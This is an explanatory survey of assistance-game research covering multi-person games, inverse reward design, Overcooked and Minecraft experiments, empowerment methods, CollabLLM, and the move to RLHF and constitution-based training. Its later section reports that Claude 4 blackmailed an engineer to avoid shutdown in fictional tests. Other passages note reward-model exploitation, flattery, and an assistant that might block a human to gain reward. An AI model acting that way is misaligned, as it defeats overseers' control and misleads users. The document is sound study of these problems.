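### Several people with different rewards

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that serves several people who want different things and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The assistant then no longer shares any one person's reward, and each person may gain by misleading it.

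Suppose an assistant watches two people set a thermostat and then holds the room at the average of their settings. One likes 20 degrees and the other 24, so if both are honest, it chooses 22. If the second person sets the thermostat to 28, the assistant chooses 24, which is what that person wants. In a second paper with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a common form of inverse reinforcement learning can be manipulated in the same way, and that a person can compute the best distortion in polynomial time. They compare this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users in 2016 and repeated racist remarks within a day because pranksters fed it extreme examples.

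A cleverer rule can't completely remove the incentive to mislead. Both papers apply Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. When people give up little by demonstrating, any deterministic rule that allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person dictate the outcome will sometimes reward dishonesty. How often it does so depends on how much people's interests conflict. In the first paper's grid world, one simulated human did best by acting honestly when the other wanted similar things, and by giving a misleading demonstration when the other wanted something different.

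Even honest people may not reveal enough for an assistant to choose well on their behalf. Suppose three people choose between A and B, and each divides one point of value between the two options. If two people slightly prefer A (0.51 to 0.49) and the third cares only about B, the totals are 1.98 for B and 1.02 for A. If the first two care only about A and the third slightly prefers B, the totals are 2.49 for A and 0.51 for B. An assistant that sees only each person's favourite can't distinguish these cases, so it will choose wrongly in one of them, and the loss grows for as long as it acts. If it were helping a single perfectly rational human, knowing that person's favourite would be enough.

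To discourage lying, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. If the person who likes 24 degrees has to work at 28 for a month to influence a single day's setting, lying isn't worth it. Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty becomes everyone's best strategy once people's own actions count for enough compared with the assistant's, and they call such games "collegial". This condition is easier to meet with a modest helper than with the very capable machines that worry Russell, which would do most of the work themselves.

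The extension also loses the result that made the original game easier to solve, because the imaginary coordinator can replace two players with one planner only when both share the same payoff. Someone also has to decide how to combine people's payoffs. Fickinger and colleagues add them up, but mention that an assistant could instead maximise the payoff of whoever does worst.

### Whether there is a goal to assist

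All these models assume that helping people means satisfying their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and that a single scale of utility can't represent values that people can't weigh against each other. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

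Part of this objection depends on a narrow meaning of "preferences". Russell uses the word for everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so it can include fairness and loyalty. Benavoli and colleagues' work on incomplete preferences also shows that the mathematics doesn't require a single scale. Neither point resolves the objection about acceptability. If a machine perfectly learns a cruel person's preferences, the game gives it no grounds for objecting to them unless the designers include the people who would suffer. Standards for social roles could provide those grounds, but people would have to agree on the standards, and Gibbard's theorem applies to that negotiation just as it does to choosing a thermostat setting.

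Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher who had attended CHAI's annual workshop, went further and asked whether people have objectives at all. He compared a person to a rainforest, whose plants and animals spend so much of their energy competing that it is hard to see the forest as pursuing any one aim. Yet cutting it down clearly harms it, and preventing that helps it. Flint suggested that a person is also only roughly an agent with goals, and that this description is inaccurate when examined closely. If so, an assistant that searches for a person's reward function is fitting a crude model, and might do better with a different concept of help.

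Rohin Shah replied that "helping" something seems to make sense only if one sees that thing as tending towards some result. Helping a tree means making it better at what it already does, such as taking in water and producing seeds. He thought that the existing mathematics relied on agents but CHAI's wider aim did not, and that researchers might extend the work to anything that reliably steers towards an outcome. Flint found this plausible. Shah also conceded that a machine that literally played an optimal strategy for the 2016 game would go wrong, mainly because the game assumes a fixed reward and people change. But he did not expect a capable AI system to need a perfect theory of agency to do people some good and avoid doing them massive harm.

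The record partly supports Shah. Researchers have relaxed the definition to allow for people who are learning, people who change and groups who disagree. But each model drops one assumption and keeps others. Chan and colleagues' arms have fixed reward distributions, Carroll and colleagues' system is given every reward function in advance, and Fickinger and colleagues' humans know exactly what they want. The earlier theorems also don't carry over automatically. For instance, the proof that an uncertain assistant never loses by waiting for a rational human requires the human to know what the action is worth. Someone who is still finding out what they like can't know that, and if the action would change someone's preferences, it isn't clear which value they are supposed to know.

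## Experiments from grid worlds to Minecraft and language models

Most of the assistants described so far existed only in proofs or in small simulations, where the simulated humans usually matched the assistant's model of human behaviour. Larger experiments can test whether assistance games are solvable at a useful size and whether the solutions help real people. Until 2025, most solved assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer.

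### Teaching by demonstration in a grid world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by testing the point of their paperclip game, that an efficient demonstration can teach the assistant poorly. On a grid map, several landmarks raise or lower the reward of the squares around them, and θ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. As in the paperclip game, the human acts first, by steering a path across the map. The assistant then moves by itself, starting from a random square.

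A simulated human who acts as if alone goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the assistant learns where that area is and little else. A human who teaches instead picks the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path τ spends near each landmark, φ_θ is the average the assistant would expect from someone with parameters θ, and η is the weight the human gives to teaching. The resulting path also visits the second-best area.

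Across 500 random values of θ, with either three or ten landmarks, the assistant lost significantly less reward after a teaching path than after an efficient one, even though it used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and did not expect to be taught. It did best when it assumed the human was fairly reliable but imperfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly. If it assumed the human was perfect, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the human could not signal which was right.

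No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew how the assistant drew its inferences. The test shows that good teaching would help such an assistant, but not that people teach this way.

### A written reward as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function, even a faulty one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava, and the robot drives straight into lava when it later encounters some.

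Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, given the environment the engineer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

The true reward gives each type of terrain a weight, and w is the list of these weights. The engineer wrote w̃ instead, with the training environment M in mind. φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows w̃ in M, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. She is therefore likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in M, whether or not it is right elsewhere. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

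P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ̃) over every reward she could have written. Since M contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, so the true weight of lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava's weight doesn't change, and the robot doesn't conclude that she is indifferent to lava because her reward leaves it out.

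That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, its average value is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward will cross it whenever that is the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case, scoring each square by the least favourable of several reward functions drawn from its belief. The robot's caution comes from this separate design choice. Neth later showed that machines which give extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information.

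In simulation, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the engineer had never defined lava as a category and the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the familiar terrain types, because it could label a lava square as the target.

The experimenters chose the faulty rewards themselves instead of collecting them from engineers. They acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method works well only if the prior includes something close to the true reward, a condition on which Russell and Yudkowsky disagree.

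In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence. That study and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assume that the designer implicitly knows the true reward.

### Cooking with real people

An assistant also has to coordinate with people once it knows what they want. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) isolated this problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. Both know the reward from the start, so there is no θ to infer.

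AI systems had beaten experts at Go and other competitive games after training against copies of themselves. This method, called self-play, is fairly safe in a competitive game because an opponent's mistake helps the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a machine chooses a move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, it chooses a move worth 8 points if the human also plays well, but gets 1 when the human doesn't.

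Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a neural network to imitate half of the recorded players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with that network. A second network, trained to imitate the other half, served as a test partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the imitation network scored considerably better with the test partner than the self-play agents did.

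Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some cases it also outscored pairs of people. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if traffic went one way, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

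The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around their partner's habits. The advantage also depended on the quality of the human model. In the two kitchens where the model imitated people poorly, the agent trained with it did less well, and a planning program that relied on an inaccurate model got stuck in loops. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without data from people.

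*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes *Overcooked* as widely used in research on human-AI collaboration, and in *CooT* (2025), people played it with seven agents. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tested four agents, and in the ring-shaped kitchen one agent exceeded the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

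*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reintroduced the hidden human preferences that assistance games are meant to handle. In one example, a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a varied pool of partners keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worthless. All its training partners wanted onion soup, so the agent had learned different ways to make onion soup but not that someone might want another kind.

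### A Minecraft game with 10^400 goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tackled the hidden goal and the coordination problem together. They built a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks of different materials. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house to be built. Both the human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but they can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the human does.

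The building space is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10^400 possible goals and more than 20,000 actions, although only a few are legal at any moment. Placing or breaking a block gives both players +1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the building further away. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study, some of which the researchers kept for testing only.

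Laidlaw and colleagues began by holding the human model fixed. Shah and colleagues had shown that this turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. It also leaves out part of the 2016 idea, because the simulated human does not change its behaviour during training to teach this particular assistant.

The first method tried was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward. The assistant it trained built none of the house. Placing a block that has probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Early in training almost every placement is wrong, so the assistant most readily learns to do nothing. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant contributed anything.

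Adjustments to PPO helped only slightly. The best version, which was rewarded only for its own actions, built about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this reward scheme could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### Four predictions and a tree search

The successful algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are correct, so its network has four outputs, or heads:

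- a policy, which suggests promising assistant actions;
- a value, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a prediction of the goal, which gives the probability of each block type at each position;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

Predicting the goal is manageable because the assistant keeps a separate set of ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions instead of listing 10^400 possible houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, since that reward depends only on the position where the block goes.

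The search repeatedly simulates what might happen next. At each step it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of trying a in earlier simulations, π is the policy head's suggestion, N(h) is the total number of actions tried after h, N(h, a) is how many of those were a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from the fourth head, works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over its belief about the goal:

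R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p(θ | h′)

where h′ is the history after both actions. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the results of the search, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that follow. The other two heads learn from the true blueprint and the human's actual moves, which the training program can see. An extra penalty stops the goal predictions from leaning too heavily on the houses seen most recently. Without it, the assistant's share of the house fell from about 25% to 18% in a smaller test. Without the network's memory of past events, the share fell to nothing.

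The new assistant built 27% of the house when paired with the same simulated human that PPO had failed to help. It cut the human's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158, while the pair completed more of the building. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit doesn't come from extra computation during play.

### Choosing a model of the builder

That simulated human imitated real players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models to find the most useful one, using 18 recorded games by five people. In half of the games, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The table compares four of the models with people building alone. A lower prediction error means that the model assigned higher probability to the people's actions.

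| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models maximise reward, and the first approximates Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind many of the theorems. Both built far faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation model predicted actions best, but its small errors accumulated until its building fell well behind people's. The piKL method searches for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitation model, and it did fairly well at both matching people's building speed and predicting their actions.

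Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. These results support the warnings about misspecified human models, but also show that 18 games can be enough to build a usable model for a narrow task.

### How much the assistant helped

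Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others that resemble common ways of training AI models. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, from 10,000 simulated games. Like an autocomplete tool, it acted when it was confident of the builder's next move. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the pretrained one and then learned to imitate the experienced human helper. Over 1,000 games with the chosen piKL human, the results were:

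| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned by imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

All four conditions completed about 90% of the house or slightly more, but the assistance game reduced the simulated human's actions by 27%, compared with about 2% for the other methods. The comparison favours the assistance game in one respect, because its agent could practise at length in a simulator that scored every block, whereas the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games with the expert helper to imitate. The researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings to get the most from those nine games.

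Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the assistance-game agent and with an expert human, in varying order. On average, they rated the agent's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the agent than alone.

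Participants particularly liked how the agent responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the agent broke the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which followed from treating the person's action as evidence about the goal, as an assistant should under the theory.

The study did not include a full RLHF baseline, so it doesn't show that assistance games do better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving it out. Researchers usually formulate RLHF for a single agent, whereas this game has two. RLHF for language models compares alternative replies to the same conversation, and the equivalent here would be comparing single actions. But more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a judge can hardly say whether stepping left is more helpful than moving up. They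 added that for language models, fine-tuning by imitation alone can often come close to RLHF. These are real difficulties, but judges could have compared longer stretches of play, and without some such test the study lacks its most important comparison, the one with RLHF.

The experiment is still the programme's strongest practical result, because real people saved effort on a task with a vast number of possible goals. But it tests only part of the original proposal. The participants had a blueprint, so they knew their assigned goal exactly, and the experiment didn't include an off switch, so it couldn't test the predictions about deference.

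### Helping without working out what people want

Some of the same Berkeley researchers have tried to avoid inferring rewards altogether. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens next. They wanted to avoid the harm a machine can do when it pursues a reward function that is slightly wrong. Their objective is

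E [ Σₜ γᵗ · I(a_H,ₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where s⁺ is a future state and I is mutual information, which measures how much the human's present action reveals about that future state. Suppose a person chooses at random between two doors that lead to different rooms. Their choice carries one bit of information about where they will end up. If crates block both doors, it carries none. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore moves the crates without needing to know which room the person prefers.

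Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable and that what people want is spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption is itself a prior over rewards, and it is unrealistic because most people are more likely to want a clean kitchen than a flooded one. The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on simple benchmarks and also worked in *Overcooked*.

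Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the programmer's next action, so predictable typing gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

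To create training examples, their method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and keeps the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

−log₂ p(continuation | code so far) < η

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next four tokens (short pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, their product is about 0.83, so the example includes all four. If the fifth has a probability of 0.5, the product falls to about 0.41 and the example ends after the fourth. The assistant then learns to produce continuations of this length.

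The method needs no human ratings, but a language model, Gemma, wrote the training programs. In tests where Gemma simulated the programmer, training a small Llama model this way more than doubled the share of programming problems the pair solved, compared with the best alternative.

Eighteen programmers then tried the Llama assistant and an untrained version that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen preferred the trained one. The participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. It made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer from it overall, about 17 compared with 21. Its benefit therefore seems to have come from fewer interruptions and less clearing up. This study used η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability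 as low as about 6%, so the assistant was much less cautious than the one in the simulation.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment is a proxy for the human's reward. That stretches the definition, because the assistant never learns what the particular person wants and the designers choose its objective in advance. Under Russell's definition, the method follows the standard model, though its objective leaves more decisions to people. The study also didn't compare the method with an assistant that infers the programmer's goal, so it doesn't show which approach helps more.

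A shared reward can also be the wrong choice when the aim is for people to manage without help. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a drone-racing coach that can take over part of the controls (*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its reward depends on how well the learner would fly without help, so it sometimes lets the learner fail. In a study with 33 people, average lap times fell by 27.9% after 40 minutes with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two earlier methods.

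Wang and colleagues say that this is not an assistance game, because the learner wants to fly well now while the coach wants the learner to fly well later. This difference in goals depends partly on how they describe the learner. Someone who signs up for coaching presumably wants to improve, and a designer could include that wish in a reward shared by the learner and the coach. An assistant that aimed only to improve the person's present performance would make the person dependent on the assistant.

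### From Minecraft to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed a way to train language models through assistance games. The actions are the user's and the assistant's messages, and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. A second language model receives this description and plays the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. When the conversation ends, a third model is given the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task. For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

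They expect a model trained like this to ask about unclear requests because it is rewarded at the end of the conversation, not for the next reply alone. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a formal or a playful article, and the reward is 1 for the right style and 0 for the wrong one. Writing immediately earns 0.5 on average. Asking first earns 0.9 if the inconvenience to the user reduces the reward by 0.1. A rater who sees only the next message may prefer a draft to a question.

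They also expect less deception, because fooling the simulated user doesn't fool a judge who knows the task, and hidden tests would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed. But if the judge makes mistakes that the assistant can learn to exploit, the assistant will again be maximising a faulty stand-in for what people want.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested a closely related method. A language model playing the user has a hidden goal g, such as a particular article it wants to end up with, and the assistant sees only the conversation. The training method scores each reply m by simulating how the conversation might continue:

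score(m) = E [ R(whole conversation | g) ]

R ≈ task success − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement

Here λ sets the penalty for long conversations, and another language model rates engagement. The simulations cover only a few turns to save computation. In the tests, simulating one to three turns ahead generally gave better results than scoring the reply alone.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table compares it with the original model and with the original prompted to ask clarifying questions. The trained version in the table learned from pairs of replies ranked by this score during training.

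| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing articles (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the best alternative. The absolute gains over the prompted model are about 2 to 4 points. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which suggests that the trained model learned something about when to ask.

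In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The study had many more participants than the Minecraft one, but it measured help with only one kind of task.

*CollabLLM* has many features of an assistance game. Only the user knows the goal, the assistant receives reward for achieving it, and asking a question can increase that reward later in the conversation. As in the Minecraft experiment, the assistant trains with a fixed human model. Unlike the Minecraft assistant, it has no separate output that represents its belief about the goal, so nobody can directly check how uncertain it is or whether its questions reflect that uncertainty.

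The engagement score is another departure from the assistance game, because it rewards the assistant for seeming collaborative whatever the user wants. In an assistance game, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does, but a model rewarded for engagement itself can gain by asking questions whose answers it doesn't need. Part of the jump in interactivity is probably also due to this score, since the model was trained on a similar judgement.

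## How language models are trained instead, and why

Developers trained the leading language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than through assistance games. They later added written principles and rewards that a computer can check.

### From video clips to instructions

RLHF took its present form a year after the assistance game, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train agents to do things that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or score, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained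 the agent to maximise the reward model's output. The comparisons and both kinds of training went on at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

Their human model was the Boltzmann rule, applied to a choice between two clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the network gives the two clips. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The agent learned the backflip from about an hour of human judgements.

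This early version kept some uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as an optimal assistant does, but left that to later work. Choosing questions by disagreement made results worse on some tasks. The agent maximised the average of the reward models' scores, regardless of how much the models disagreed.

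OpenAI then used the method to make language models follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a single reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts and learned to write ones that the reward model scored higher. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

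### One score in place of a belief

The last stage of training maximises

E [ r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a reply and r is the reward model's score. π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage began, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The penalty is there because the reward model is a reliable judge only of replies like those it has seen. A language model that moves too far from its starting point can find replies that score well and are bad. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary training on internet text, to restore skills that RLHF had damaged.

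The policy that maximises this expression is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

Suppose a user asks for a shorter version of a report, and the starting model is equally likely to write a page or a paragraph. Raters prefer the page 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the page about 0.41 higher than the paragraph, the gap that reproduces their choices. With λ = 1, the trained model writes a page 60% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it writes a page more than 99.9% of the time, so its behaviour barely reflects the raters' disagreement.

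The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, but it assigns probabilities to replies, whereas an assistant in an assistance game would assign them to what the user wants. If that assistant thought it 60% likely that the user wanted one thing and 40% likely that they wanted another, it would ask, provided the answer was worth the trouble. Under RLHF, the model asks only if raters score a question above a draft. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts when the task was very unclear, so some of the cases where a question would have helped most never entered the data.

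The raters are also a poor substitute for the second player. They did not write the prompts, so they had to guess what the user meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters might guess wrong. They followed OpenAI's instructions, were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had no task of their own to finish and no reason to teach the model anything except how they ranked its outputs.

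Each round of training consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. The prompt could include an earlier conversation, so the model could learn to use what a user had already told it. But it received no reward for any benefit a reply would bring later in the conversation. The reward model stays fixed while the language model is trained against it. Developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the process, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of replies from models trained only by imitation.

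### What laboratories use now

From 2022, Anthropic replaced some human comparisons with a language model's judgements of which reply better followed a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. This reduced the need for human raters but still produced a score for the model being trained to maximise.

By 2025 developers were combining many kinds of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model first imitates ideal replies and then trains on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's staff choose the weight of each signal, and the company says choosing the right set of signals is difficult. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists human preference data alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving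 and theorem-proving.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Nobody has to judge the reply, so the model can't increase its reward through flattery. These tasks resemble chess and Go, where Russell grants that fixed objectives work well. But a program can pass its tests and still not do what the user wanted.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its methods as this kind of training grew. When the company trained Claude 4 in 2025, most of its alignment data was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations without tool use. That had been enough for a chatbot, but in tests using fictional scenarios where the model acted by itself, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, the kind of behaviour that the off-switch game was meant to prevent.

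The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This cut misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score replies in RLHF worked even worse, and the researchers concluded that this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such settings. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

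Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about its constitution, stories about AI systems that behave admirably, high-quality example replies and a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that training after the initial stage aims at the values in the constitution, and that paid workers still choose between replies. The constitution is much richer than a single score, and Claude learns it partly as text. But the reinforcement learning stage still maximises rewards that people or programs define in advance, and Anthropic does not describe any part of training in which the model keeps an explicit belief about a particular user's reward function.

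### Why developers took this route

According to *AssistanceZero*, researchers had largely dismissed assistance games in complex settings because planning under uncertainty seemed intractable and nobody had an accurate enough model of how people respond to an assistant. This explanation comes from supporters of the approach, so it is only indirect evidence of what developers were thinking.

The difficulty of planning is a strong explanation for the choices of 2017 and 2022, but a weaker one for current practice. Planning in assistance games is PSPACE-hard in general, and in 2018 exact methods could handle only a few recipes in a simulated kitchen. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, judged the assistance game the most general of the methods he surveyed but doubted that anyone could solve it at scale. RLHF on single replies avoids the problem because there is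 no later turn to plan for. Longer conversations remained difficult even without a belief to track. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried training models over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to improve on training over one or two. Still, worst-case results don't rule out good approximations, and the Minecraft assistant showed in 2025 that one could work.

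The lack of a human model seems at least as important. RLHF needs one too, but it only has to predict which reply a rater will prefer. InstructGPT's reward models predicted this correctly about 72% of the time for raters whose choices they had trained on and 70% for other raters, close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other. An assistance game for conversation needs a model of what a user with a particular aim would type next, after any reply the assistant might give. Nothing could do this until language models could imitate people well. By 2024 Williams and colleagues could use a small Llama model to simulate most of their users, though it behaved too unrealistically in one set of scenarios and they had to use a stronger model there. This obstacle has therefore also shrunk, partly because of language models that developers trained without assistance games.

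A third explanation is that pretrained models already know a lot about what people want. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data for following instructions was in English, yet the model also followed instructions in other languages. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and imitation, and little from reinforcement learning, but warned against extending this to other models. Models also pick up bad expectations from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail partly because it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

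In assistance-game terms, pretraining provides a good prior over θ. This made it less urgent to learn people's wishes from scratch, and it helps explain why RLHF, a fairly crude method, gave such good results. It is a weaker reason to prefer RLHF to assistance games, which also need a good prior. A prior about people in general also doesn't settle what a particular user wants, such as whether an answer should be a page or a paragraph.

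Comparison data were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36. Their contractors answered most questions in three to five seconds and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Ranking nine replies to one prompt gives 36 comparisons. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. To train a machine on an assistance game directly with people, a developer would need someone to play alongside it throughout training, often for thousands of hours. The alternative is to simulate the person, which requires a human model that developers still lack.

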